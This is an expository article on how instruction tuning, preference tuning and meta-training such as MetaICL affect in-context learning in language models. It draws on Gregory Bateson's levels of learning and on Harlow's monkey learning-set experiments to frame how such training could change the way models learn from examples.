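# Instruction tuning, meta-training and preference tuning as changes to how language models learn in context

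## In-context learning and the training stages that come before it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of examples or information in its prompt, the text a user gives it, with no change to the model itself. A model trained only to predict text can often sort film reviews or answer trivia questions more accurately after a handful of worked examples. Developers usually train such a model further before releasing it to the public, using instructions paired with good answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. Researchers have also tried training models on sequences of examples, so that the models practise learning from them. Such further training generally makes models easier to use. It also affects how they use the examples in a prompt, though this effect is less clear.

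### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a long series of arithmetic operations that use stored numbers called weights, or parameters. To train the model, a program runs it on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

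Nothing in this procedure mentions a task. To get one done, a person has to write a text whose likeliest continuation is the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this prompt for judging film reviews:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The first two lines are labelled examples. The last line contains a new review and ends where its label would go. The tester compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and takes the more probable one as the model's answer. The layout and examples, rather than explicit instructions, have to show that only these two answers count and what distinguishes them.

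Examples in a prompt can convey a good deal. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on a standard set of film-review sentences. The largest version labelled 71.6% of them correctly with no examples, 93.3% with one and 95.6% with eight. A much smaller version, with 2.7 billion weights, rose from 57.2% to 67.3% with one example, then fell to 54.0% with eight, close to chance. The smaller version's accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the order of one pair of examples lowered it from 88.5% to 51.3%.

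The model's weights do not change during this process. The activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes to make a prediction, differ from one prompt to another. The two labelled reviews change the activations at the end of the third line, and this changes the probabilities. The reviews have no effect on later prompts that don't include them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and its effects stay in the weights for every later prompt.

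### GPT-3 and the vocabulary of shots

OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown a weak form of the ability, scoring only 4% on one question-answering benchmark. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models would do better. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and a series of smaller models, and made the first systematic study of what examples in a prompt can do. Their names for the test conditions became standard in the field. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was the highest at the time among models that answer without looking anything up, including models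 fine-tuned for the task.

On most tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grew with model size. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with many solved examples in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues describe training and in-context learning as two loops. In the outer loop, training changes the weights and, as a by-product, gives the model an ability to adapt to tasks or at least to recognise them. The inner loop is the model's adaptation to a single prompt, which happens only in the activations. Any later training resumes the outer loop, so it could change how the model adapts to a prompt as well as the knowledge stored in its weights.

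### From base model to chat model

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied collection of text, often trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by continuing with more questions, since both are plausible text.

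In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect many tasks, phrase each as an instruction and attach a good answer. For example, an item might ask whether a review is favourable and supply the answer "Positive". This form of supervised fine-tuning changes the training text but, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes, still uses the next-token loss. Afterwards, a model will usually attempt a task from the instruction alone. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectrum Tuning* that instruction-tuned models prompted zero-shot have even outperformed base models prompted few-shot, so people no longer need examples just to get a model to attempt a familiar task.

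Preference tuning then trains the model to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the instruction-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model. Direct preference optimization, which needs less computation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

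Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. For reasoning and agent work, they often leave out preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A post-trained model, meaning a released chat model that has been through some such sequence of training stages, is therefore not always preference-tuned. Papers also confusingly call any post-trained model "instruction-tuned", whatever other training it has had.

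Meta-training, like instruction tuning, comes directly after pretraining, but it is mainly a research technique and not a separate stage in the standard sequence. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained model on sequences that each contained several examples of one task. Meta-training overlaps with instruction tuning, because some instruction-tuning collections also include solved examples in their prompts.

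Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions from every training stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took roughly 56 days, of which about 47 went into the base model and 9 into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together. The base model was also trained on some instruction data, which they deliberately included in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. Comparing a recent base model with its post-trained version may therefore understate the effect of instructions, since both have been trained on some.

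### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Experiments on in-context learning mostly report accuracy, the share of test items that the model answers correctly. Accuracy does not measure how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, but loss does. Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over items, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 for a correct answer that had probability 0.8 and 4.61 for one that had probability 0.01.

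Suppose two models each label 80 of 100 reviews correctly. One gives every answer it chooses a probability of 0.8, and the other gives every answer 0.99. Their accuracy is the same, but the cautious model has an average loss of 0.50 and the confident one 0.93, nearly all of it from the 20 mistakes. The cautious model is also well calibrated: when it gives an answer a probability of 80%, that answer is right 80% of the time. The other model is overconfident. (The "calibration" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper is something else, a correction for a model's lean towards one label. With "N/A" in place of "Amazing." in the prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, and their method rescales the probabilities until such an empty input comes out even.)

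Loss is particularly useful where there is no single right answer, such as when predicting how one person will reply to a survey. Sorensen and colleagues measure the loss on each output given all the examples before it, which captures small shifts in probability that don't change the top answer. Neither loss nor accuracy shows how the prompt produced the answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates copying a nearby example from combining information across the prompt, and about a third of their 17 models favoured the copied answer. Snapshots taken during training showed that models began to favour the relevant parts of the prompt long before their accuracy rose above chance.

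### Task recognition and task learning

A few examples may improve a model's accuracy in at least two ways. The model may use them to recognize a task it could already do, or to learn a new rule. Brown and colleagues left open which of these happens in GPT-3. They thought it varied by task, since the model must have learned translation in pretraining but could plausibly learn to use an invented word from the prompt.

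Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning, and proposed a test to distinguish them. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels but not how they are paired. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, which the model already learned to do in pretraining. If a model relied on recognition alone, shuffling the labels among the examples would not change its probabilities for a new review. In task learning, the model learns the mapping itself from the input-label pairs, so the pairing is essential.

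To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition they drew the example labels at random, so a model could still recognize the task but could not learn it from the labels. In another they removed the task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, reassigned for every prompt, so a model could no longer recognize the task from the wording of the instructions or labels. With random labels, even a model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, and accuracy rose with both model size and number of examples. Given 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct labels.

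This helps with a disagreement about scale. Van Duijn and colleagues write that in-context learning emerges in models beyond hundreds of billions of weights. That threshold is far too high for recognition, and Pan and colleagues found learning from arbitrary labels in a model with 66 billion weights. GPT-3's rise from 71.6% to 93.3% on film reviews also probably came mostly from recognizing the task and its format, since a single labelled review can hardly teach the difference between praise and complaint.

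The distinction between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that handles arbitrary symbols might be mapping the pattern back onto a concept from pretraining, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. Researchers can settle the question in small artificial settings, where they choose every training task. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reserves "true" in-context learning for success on a task that was not among those used in training. Nobody can list all the training tasks for a model trained on much of the web.

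Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning rely on mostly different parts of the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads moved the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and largely different heads moved it towards the correct label within that set. Training can also shift the balance between the two abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both through pretraining and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was weaker where the competition was stronger.

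When a fine-tuned model scores higher on an ordinary few-shot test, the score alone does not show what has improved. Wei and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for instruction tuning in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Relying more on what words normally mean would raise the score, and so would getting better at learning a mapping from examples. The two changes would have different effects if the examples called for something unusual.

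Later training changes the model's weights, but does it change only what the model answers, or also how it learns from a prompt? The anthropologist Gregory Bateson made a similar distinction for animals and people. He called it Learning I when they correct their choice within a fixed set of alternatives, and Learning II when that process changes, for example because the set of alternatives changes.

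## Bateson's levels of learning and how to test for them

Bateson, an anthropologist who also worked in psychiatry, wrote most of *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication* in 1964 and added a part on Learning III in 1971. He argues that behavioural scientists misunderstand one another because they use the word "learning" for several kinds of change without saying which kind they mean. He based his levels of learning on experiments with animals and people, but they could also describe changes in a language model.

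### Two kinds of wrong choice

Bateson starts from an analogy with motion. Velocity is a change of position, and acceleration is a change of velocity. In the same way, an animal can change its response to a signal, and the way it changes its responses can also change. He then ranks kinds of learning by the errors they correct.

The lowest level is zero learning, in which an organism gives much the same response to a signal every time, and trial and error does not correct the response, whether it is right or wrong. Reflexes and ingrained habits come close to this. Bateson also counts "learning" from the factory whistle that it is noon as zero learning, since the whistle conveys the same information every day.

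Learning I means correcting a choice within a fixed set. It covers most of what psychologists studied as learning in the laboratory, such as a dog beginning to salivate at a buzzer or an animal discovering which action brings food.

Learning II, a change in how Learning I works, can correct the set of alternatives a learner chooses from. Suppose a monkey sees a cube and a cylinder, which swap sides at random, and food is always under the cube. A monkey that chooses between the objects and picks the cylinder has the right set but makes the wrong choice within it. A monkey that chooses between left and right has the wrong set and will find food only about half the time, whichever side it settles on. Bateson also mentions cases where two sets share a member, so that a learner can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a monkey that goes left gets the food when the cube happens to be on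 the left. Bateson expects this sort of error to reinforce itself.

Learning III is a change in the process of Learning II, such as a correction to a system of sets. Bateson thinks people sometimes achieve it but other mammals probably cannot. He supposes that Learning IV does not occur in any adult organism on earth.

### A player that computes everything and learns nothing

An organism's level of learning does not depend on how clever its behaviour looks. Bateson illustrates this with the player in John von Neumann's theory of games, a mathematical fiction that performs every computation the game requires and always acts on the result. This player can work out when it is worth using a move to get information. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, it can work out that it should choose heads or tails at random, because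 any pattern would help the opponent. It can also detect the opponent's strategy and respond to it.

The player can still lose, because the move that was most probably right may turn out to be wrong. Discovering this does not make it more skilled, because it had already used all the available information correctly. When the same problem comes back, the player will consider the same alternatives, do the same computations and reach the same decision. Bateson therefore credits it with only zero learning.

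Exploring, gambling and outwitting an opponent are therefore not in themselves evidence of a higher level of learning. A rat exploring a maze might be using only zero learning. To show Learning I, an observer has to see the animal respond differently when the same situation returns.

### Contexts that recur

Strictly speaking, no situation occurs twice. When a dog hears the buzzer for the twentieth time, the nineteen earlier times could count as part of its present situation. On that description, the dog has not changed. It was always disposed to stay dry-mouthed in the first situation and salivate in the twentieth, and it has only told the two apart. All learning would then be zero learning, and every behaviour would count as genetic rather than learned.

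To avoid this, Bateson assumes that a context can recur, and he admits that his whole thesis fails without this premise. He also means it as a hypothesis about animals, which he thinks divide their experience into stretches (he calls this "punctuation") and treat some of these as the same. The premise is reasonable, but two observers who disagree about what counts as the same context may also disagree about which level of learning they have seen.

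Bateson uses "context" to mean all the events that indicate to an organism which set of alternatives it must choose from. He calls signals that mainly serve this purpose context markers. For example, a dog experienced in laboratory work may take the harness as a sign that a certain kind of session is starting. The audience at *Hamlet* knows from the playbills, the seating and the curtain that it is watching a play, so nobody calls the police when the hero discusses suicide. Often there is no separate marker, and the organism has to infer the context from the events themselves.

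People punctuate their dealings with each other too. Suppose A acts, B responds and A acts again. If both take A's first act as an order, B's as obedience and A's second as a reward, Bateson would say that A dominates B. If they take A's first act as a sign of weakness, B's as help and A's second as an acknowledgement, he would say that A depends on B. An order can look much like a cry for help, so it may not be possible to tell which it is from the acts alone. Bateson thinks Learning II consists of changes in punctuation and in the use of context markers, and the set of alternatives changes along with these.

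### Learning faster in a new context

Bateson's main example contrasts Pavlovian experiments, in which food follows the buzzer whatever the animal does, with instrumental ones, in which food comes only if the animal does the right thing. An animal shows Learning II if long experience of one kind of experiment leads it to act in a later situation as though the same rule applied.

The animal should need fewer trials to learn the correct behaviour in the new situation if its expectation is right, and more if it is wrong. Learning II is therefore not the same as getting better at learning. For example, an animal used to Pavlovian experiments might never start the trial and error that would show it that its own actions now matter.

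Bateson had described the first effect more than twenty years earlier. *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* (Visser, 2003) reports that the psychologist Lawrence Frank had told Bateson that laboratory animals become "test-wise" and learn new tasks faster than animals new to experiments. In 1942 Bateson named ordinary learning "proto-learning", and the gradual change in its speed over a series of similar experiments "deutero-learning". He illustrated the idea with two graphs of imaginary data, described in *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019). One showed three learning curves, each steeper than the last, and the other plotted the score after a fixed number of trials against the number of experiments. Bateson doubted that anyone could collect the real data. In a passage quoted in *"Learning to Learn" in the 1940s* (Thomas, 1999), he pointed out that it was far from clear what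 would make two experiments "similar".

The psychologist Clark Hull had already found that people who memorized sequences of syllables improved from one session to the next, each approaching a personal limit. Remembering the last session's syllables would not have helped with a new sequence and would more probably have interfered. Bateson concludes that Hull's subjects had adapted to the task of rote learning itself. Hull put the curves showing this improvement in an appendix because his mathematical model of rote learning did not cover them. Bateson takes this as confirmation that no theory of one level can explain the next, but the limits of one model are not enough to show that.

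Harry Harlow of the University of Wisconsin made the subject famous with a 1949 experiment. Medin (1972) describes its design and results in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. In each problem, a monkey chose between the two objects over a number of trials, and one of them brought a reward. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, so it could not show that it had learned anything until the second.

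On the first 8 problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, which is about chance, and improved gradually over the later trials. On the last 112 problems, they were right on the second trial more than 90% of the time, so they did nearly all their learning in a single trial. Medin rules out two other explanations for this change. Monkeys in such experiments normally practise moving objects to get food before the problems begin, so they are not just getting used to the equipment. The problems also don't share a solution, since a feature that goes with reward in one may not do so in the next. Instead, the monkeys carry over a policy that psychologists call "win-stay, lose-shift", which means keeping to the first object if it brought food and otherwise switching to the other.

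*Structure learning in action*, a later discussion of such experiments, distinguishes learning which object is rewarded from learning that every problem has one rewarded and one unrewarded object. The first is Learning I, and the second fits Bateson's definition of Learning II because it changes how the first proceeds.

It is less certain that Harlow's monkeys also changed their set of alternatives. When the correct object first moved to the other side, Harlow found errors of the kind a monkey choosing by side would make, and he reported that these faded with practice. But Medin reports that in a later study they did not fade relative to errors on comparable trials where the object had stayed on the same side. Monkeys that favoured one side accounted for only a small part of the errors. The curve is good evidence that the process of Learning I changed, but weak evidence about what changed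 in it.

Harlow thought his monkeys had acquired a general ability instead of hundreds of separate habits, and he doubted that they would do much better than chance on the old problems. But in later experiments, monkeys that had already formed a learning set still did well on particular pairs of objects after a day. Medin argues that the monkeys' improvement across problems needs no complex abstraction. On his account, monkeys come to anticipate reward when they look at an object, and this anticipation guides their choices and generalizes from one problem to the next. If he is right, the process that produces Learning II may be quite ordinary. Bateson's definition would still hold, because it concerns what changes and not how, but his view that each level needs its own kind of explanation would be weaker.

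### Wrong expectations, reversals and replacement

The prediction of slower learning also has some support. In one experiment that Medin reviews, squirrel monkeys were slower to form a learning set after 3,000 trials with objects that brought a reward only half the time. A natural reading is that they had learned not to use the objects to predict food.

*Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations* describes a more direct test. Monkeys solved six problems in which only colour mattered, or six in which only shape did, and then the experimenters switched each group to the other kind. The monkeys trained on colour had difficulty with shape, but those trained on shape learned colour easily. Neither kind of problem had been harder at the start, so the difficulty probably came from the earlier training. A wrong expectation can therefore slow learning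 after a switch in one direction without noticeably slowing it in the other, so the absence of a delay is poor evidence that an animal has no expectation.

Repeated reversals are a further test of Learning II. An animal first learns that X is correct and Y is not. Once it has mastered this, the experimenter swaps the two, and swaps them again each time the animal masters the new rule. If the animal needs fewer trials for later reversals than for early ones, it has learned something about reversal, which Bateson counts as Learning II. If every reversal takes as long as the first, the animal has only replaced one piece of Learning I with another.

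Mere replacement can look impressive. An animal that used to choose X every time and now chooses Y every time has completely changed its behaviour, but it may be no better at changing than before. Testing whether it has improved requires a series of reversals. Harlow tested young monkeys this way, and Thomas writes that after enough reversals, a monkey often needs only one trial without food to learn that the rule has changed.

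Averages in such experiments can mislead when fewer animals complete each later reversal. In *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi*, 12 animals had 80 sessions each, and the number of sessions they needed fell significantly from one reversal to the next. But only nine animals completed a second reversal, six a third, two a fourth and one a fifth. The later averages include only the animals that learned quickly enough to get that far, so part of the fall could be due to the absence of slower animals rather than to individual animals improving.

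A change that carries over to new material is more convincing. Medin describes chimpanzees that practised repeated reversals of a single pair of objects and then used the first trial efficiently as soon as they met new pairs. Monkeys seem to need more variety. After 2,000 trials on the same six problems, one group did no better on new problems than monkeys with no such training. Another group practised on every pairing of only four objects, so an object could be correct in one problem and wrong in the next. This group did excellently on new problems from the start.

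Failure on these tests can also mislead. In the 1960s researchers used learning sets to rank species by intelligence, and rats did poorly, with 60% correct on the second trial after 1,800 problems. Those problems relied on sight, but two later experimenters gave three rats problems in which they chose among three scented balls. Thomas reports that on problems 16 to 30 these rats were right on the second trial 87% of the time. The earlier rats may have been able to learn how to learn but unable to see the objects well enough.

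In Bateson's last laboratory example, an animal learns to tell a circle from an ellipse, and the experimenter then makes the two shapes more and more alike until no animal could distinguish them. The animal becomes severely disturbed. An animal without the earlier training does not react this way to an unpredictable signal, and neither does a trained one if the usual sights and smells of the laboratory are missing. Bateson explains that these sights and smells are context markers, which the trained animal still takes as a sign to discriminate when it can now only guess. Removing the markers while keeping the task the same is therefore another way to look for Learning II.

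### The porpoises that had to invent

Visser describes in detail a case that Bateson watched himself at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. Karen Pryor, who ran the training there, wanted to show audiences the first steps of teaching a porpoise, so at each show the trainers rewarded a porpoise named Malia for an action they had not rewarded before. After 14 shows they ran out of actions. In the next show Malia suddenly produced a series of new ones, such as leaping upside down.

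At Bateson's urging, Pryor repeated the procedure with a second porpoise, Hou, while observers kept records. For 15 sessions Hou mostly repeated the actions that had earned fish before, or went through a fixed routine of swimming patterns. Before the 16th session Hou became very excited, and then performed eight striking actions, four of which nobody had seen in the species before.

The set of alternatives seems to have changed here from actions that had worked before to actions not yet tried, and that change is harder to see in Harlow's curve. But the experiment is a much weaker measurement than Harlow's, because it followed one animal and the trainers sometimes gave it a free fish or taught it an action to keep it from giving up. Harlow had also published his results well over a decade earlier, and Bateson's own essay cites them, although Visser calls the porpoises the first experimental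 evidence for deutero-learning.

### Premises that confirm themselves

Outside the laboratory, Bateson finds Learning II mainly in what people call character. A fatalistic person acts like a long-time subject of a Pavlovian experiment, who can see what is coming but cannot affect it. Psychotherapy patients who treat the therapist as they once treated a parent apply an old way of punctuating events to a new relationship.

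Bateson claims that such learning is almost impossible to remove. He argues that a way of punctuating events, like a way of seeing an inkblot, is neither true nor false, so no fact can refute it. It also shapes behaviour in ways that help to produce the expected result. Someone who believes that effort brings reward will respond to failure by trying something else and will keep the belief, just as a person who believes in magic does not give it up when a spell fails. Habits of this kind formed in infancy are therefore likely to last for life.

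The argument is strongest where learners control what they find out. A fatalist who never tries anything, for example, will never discover that trying works. The argument is much weaker for Harlow's monkeys, which had to choose an object on every trial and saw at once whether they were right. The squirrel monkeys that had been through 3,000 unhelpful trials were slower to form a learning set, but not unable to. Bateson is sure that therapists can help patients replace old premises, for instance by getting them to act in ways that bring the premises into question.

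For Learning III, people would have to become better at changing their premises, or learn to limit the habits they form. Replacing one premise with another is not enough, for the same reason that a single reversal is not Learning II. Bateson thinks that contradictions between premises can drive a person to Learning III, and that it happens occasionally in psychotherapy and religious conversion. He warns that the attempt can end in psychosis. He calls this part of the essay speculation and offers no experiment to test it.

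### Disputes over the ladder

Bateson took the idea of levels from Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which holds that a class cannot be a member of itself. The class of chairs, for example, is not a chair. Reversal learning fits this theory quite well, since each reversal is a set of trials and the animal learns something about a set of such sets. The analogy with motion is a poor fit, because acceleration is a change in velocity, not a class of velocities. Bateson treats the hierarchy of classes and the hierarchy of rates of change as though they were the same.

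Bateson calls the analogy with logic partial, and he doubts that Russell's theory applies to signals without sharp boundaries, such as the brisk movements from which a dog can tell that its master is about to take it for a walk. According to Visser, Bateson liked to use exact theorems as a source of ideas, and used data to illustrate concepts more than to prove them. The tests are easier to defend than the logic, because whether a monkey learns its three-hundredth problem faster than its first can be measured without relying on Russell's theory.

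Von Goldammer and Paul (2007), in an article also titled *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication*, object that Bateson's categories describe only the results of learning and do not explain how a learner gets from one level to the next. The objection is fair, and it means that the tests can detect a change in how an animal learns but cannot identify its cause.

Bateson also points out that his ladder has no level for statements about how the levels are related, though his essay consists largely of such statements. He concludes that the true structure must branch and that some learning must fall to the side of the ladder. He leaves open whether non-adjacent levels, such as Learning III and Learning I, affect each other directly.

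Later writers have disagreed about what deutero-learning means. Tosey (2006), in *Bateson's Levels Of Learning*, objects to treating the levels as stages in which higher means better. The levels operate at the same time, so a student learning a subject also picks up the unspoken rules for success in the classroom. A pattern that helped a child cope with a parent may later cause trouble with an employer. Tosey adds that "learning to learn" often means only study skills, which are Learning I. In management theory, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed the related idea of "double-loop learning", which is a deliberate inquiry into one's own assumptions, whereas Bateson's Learning II is mostly unconscious.

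Visser objects instead that later users have turned deutero-learning into a property of individual minds, whereas for Bateson it belonged to the interaction between two parties. The essay supports this reading, since Bateson writes that nobody is "resourceful" or "fatalistic" in a vacuum. But he allows the other party to be a thing as well as a person, so a monkey and a tray of objects would qualify. On this view, an experimenter who finds that an animal learns faster under one arrangement would have to vary the arrangement before calling this a trait of the animal.

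## Meta-training on sequences of examples

Harlow's monkeys became better at learning by solving hundreds of problems that had the same form but different objects. Meta-training gives a language model similar practice by changing the task from one sequence of examples to the next. If this works, the model should make better use of examples even on tasks it has never trained on.

### The MetaICL procedure

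Min and colleagues start from a pretrained model and a collection of tasks, each with many solved examples. An example pairs an input x with an answer y, such as a film review with the word "positive". Each training step in MetaICL works like this:

1. Pick one task at random.
2. Pick k + 1 examples of that task at random.
3. Join them into a single text, x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}, without the last answer.
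4. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the missing answer a higher probability.

Training maximises P(y_{k+1} | x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}), the probability of the last answer given everything before it. The earlier answers serve only as context, and the loss does not include the model's predictions of them. With k = 2, a sequence could be two labelled reviews followed by a third to label, as in Zhao and colleagues' prompt.

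Testing uses the same layout, with k solved examples and one new input from a task the model has not trained on.

If k = 0, the sequence contains a single input and training maximises P(y | x), which is ordinary multitask training. The model has to store what it learns about each task in its weights and identify the task from the input alone. Min and colleagues trained a model this way on the same tasks and tested it without examples, as a baseline.

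A "channel" version of this meta-training swaps inputs and answers. The model reads y_1, x_1, ..., y_k, x_k, y_{k+1} and learns to produce the input x_{k+1}. To label a new review, the tester puts each candidate label in the last position and picks the one that makes the review most probable. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y)P(y), so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the input most probable is also the most probable label given that input. The model never has to predict the label, so a general bias towards a word such as "positive" doesn't directly affect the choice.

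### The 2021 experiment

Min and colleagues used 142 English datasets, covering text classification, question answering, paraphrase detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They split these into training and test tasks in seven ways, with no task in both sets, and tested 52 tasks in total. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 770 million weights, and k was 16. They added no instructions and did not rephrase the data, so only the examples showed what the task was.

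The scores below are averages over test tasks and over five random sets of examples. Classification scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, and scores for other tasks are accuracies. "Untuned" means GPT-2 Large without meta-training. The last column shows GPT-J, an untuned model with 6 billion weights, used in the channel direction.

| Training tasks → test tasks | Untuned, 16 examples | Multitask, no examples | MetaICL | Untuned, channel | Channel MetaICL | GPT-J, channel |
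|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 35.6 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| Classification → other classification | 37.4 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Non-classification → classification | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Question answering → other question answering | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.0 |
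| Other tasks → inference | 34.0 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase | 33.7 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 |

Meta-training on tasks with large datasets and testing on tasks with small ones, a common situation in practice, raised the score from 38.2 to 43.3. The largest gain was on natural language inference, from 34.0 to 49.0, although none of the training tasks involved it. The channel version outperformed its untuned counterpart in all seven splits.

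The standard version of MetaICL lost 1.6 points on question answering when it had trained only on other kinds of task, and it fell from 33.7 to 33.1 on paraphrase. A model that always gives the same one of two equally common labels has a macro-F1 of 33.3, and MetaICL's worst paraphrase score over the five sets of examples was the same as its average. It was probably giving one label throughout, whatever the examples were. The channel version scored 52.2 on the same tasks, so the examples contained usable information.

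Meta-training made up for much of the difference in size between MetaICL and GPT-J, though not reliably. Min and colleagues write that MetaICL matches or outperforms GPT-J, which has nearly eight times as many weights. It does so on three splits and trails by a point or less on three more, but it trails by about 5 points on question answering when MetaICL was trained on other tasks.

On the small datasets, a meta-trained model that was then fine-tuned on the 16 examples scored 52.0, while channel MetaICL, which only had them in its prompt, scored 49.1, so even after meta-training the model did not make full use of the examples in its prompt.

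### Number and variety of training tasks

Min and colleagues repeated the training for small datasets with 7, 15 or 30 of the 61 training tasks, making ten random selections of each size. The average score rose with the number of tasks, but also depended noticeably on which tasks they picked.

*MetaICL: Learning to Learn In Context* also compares training on two sets of 13 tasks. The varied set included question answering, inference, relation extraction and sentiment analysis, while the narrow set contained only sentiment analysis, topic classification and hate speech detection. Standard MetaICL scored 45.6 after training on the varied set and 38.8 after the narrow one, barely above the untuned model's 38.2. The channel version was less sensitive to the choice of set, scoring 47.2 and 45.3.

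Standard MetaICL also scored higher with the 13 varied tasks than with all 61 (45.6 against 43.3), so a good selection of tasks can matter more than their number. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some papers use "diversity" to mean the number of tasks of one kind, while others mean the number of different kinds. The comparison of the two sets of 13 tasks concerns the number of kinds.

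### Did the model learn better or recognize better?

The test tasks were new, so the gains show that practice with examples can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. It is harder to say whether the gains come from better task learning or better task recognition.

There are good reasons to suspect task recognition. Training on the large datasets ran for 30,000 steps of eight sequences each, so each of the 61 tasks came up thousands of times. The rule for a task never changed, so a model could store it in its weights and use the examples only to identify the task. The labels were also ordinary words, which gave further clues about the task.

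A smaller experiment with instructions supports the same conclusion. On 12 test tasks, the untuned model scored 34.5 from examples alone, and meta-training raised this to 40.4. But adding a written instruction to the untuned model's prompt raised its score to 45.2, above the 43.2 that standard MetaICL reached with instructions. Much of the untuned model's difficulty was apparently in identifying the task. Channel MetaICL with instructions scored highest, at 46.9, so meta-training did more than substitute for instructions.

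The untuned baseline had examples in its prompt but no multitask training, and the multitask baseline was tested without examples. Some of MetaICL's advantage could therefore come from combining multitask training with prompt examples, which each help separately, rather than from practice with sequences of examples. Testing the multitask model with examples would have shown how much that practice adds to training on the same tasks.

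Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) independently developed nearly the same method in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*. Their sequences also contain an instruction, so training maximises the probability of the answer given the instruction, a few examples and the new input. They used at most five examples per sequence and models with fewer than a billion weights.

One of the two test collections used for in-context tuning has 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, 73 of them for testing. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item, so guessing gives 50%. With five examples, GPT-2 Large scored 58.3% before in-context tuning and 69.8% after it. But a version trained and tested with instructions alone reached 66.3%, so most of the improvement did not require examples.

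Examples mattered more in the other collection, in which a model completes facts such as the object of a relation. Chen and colleagues removed common answers from this collection because untuned models were getting some answers right by repeating names from the prompt. Their largest model, with 900 million weights, was then right 21.9% of the time after tuning with instructions alone and 28.8% after tuning with instructions and five examples. The untuned model was right 23.7% of the time when given five examples.

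In-context tuning also did better than model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), an older method that changes the weights for every new task. During MAML training, an inner loop updates the weights on a task's few examples, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that such updates work well. On the yes-or-no tasks with GPT-2 Large, MAML scored 63.9%. Chen and colleagues think in-context tuning benefits from a pretrained model's tendency to match patterns in text.

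Tuning made the models' scores less sensitive to the order and choice of examples in the prompt. For GPT-2 Large on the yes-or-no tasks, the variance due to order fell from 8.84 to 1.58, and the variance due to the choice of examples fell from 20.33 to 11.62. The drop in sensitivity to order is a clear improvement, since order is irrelevant in these tasks. The other drop is ambiguous, because it could mean that the model learns well from any reasonable set of examples or that it uses the examples less.

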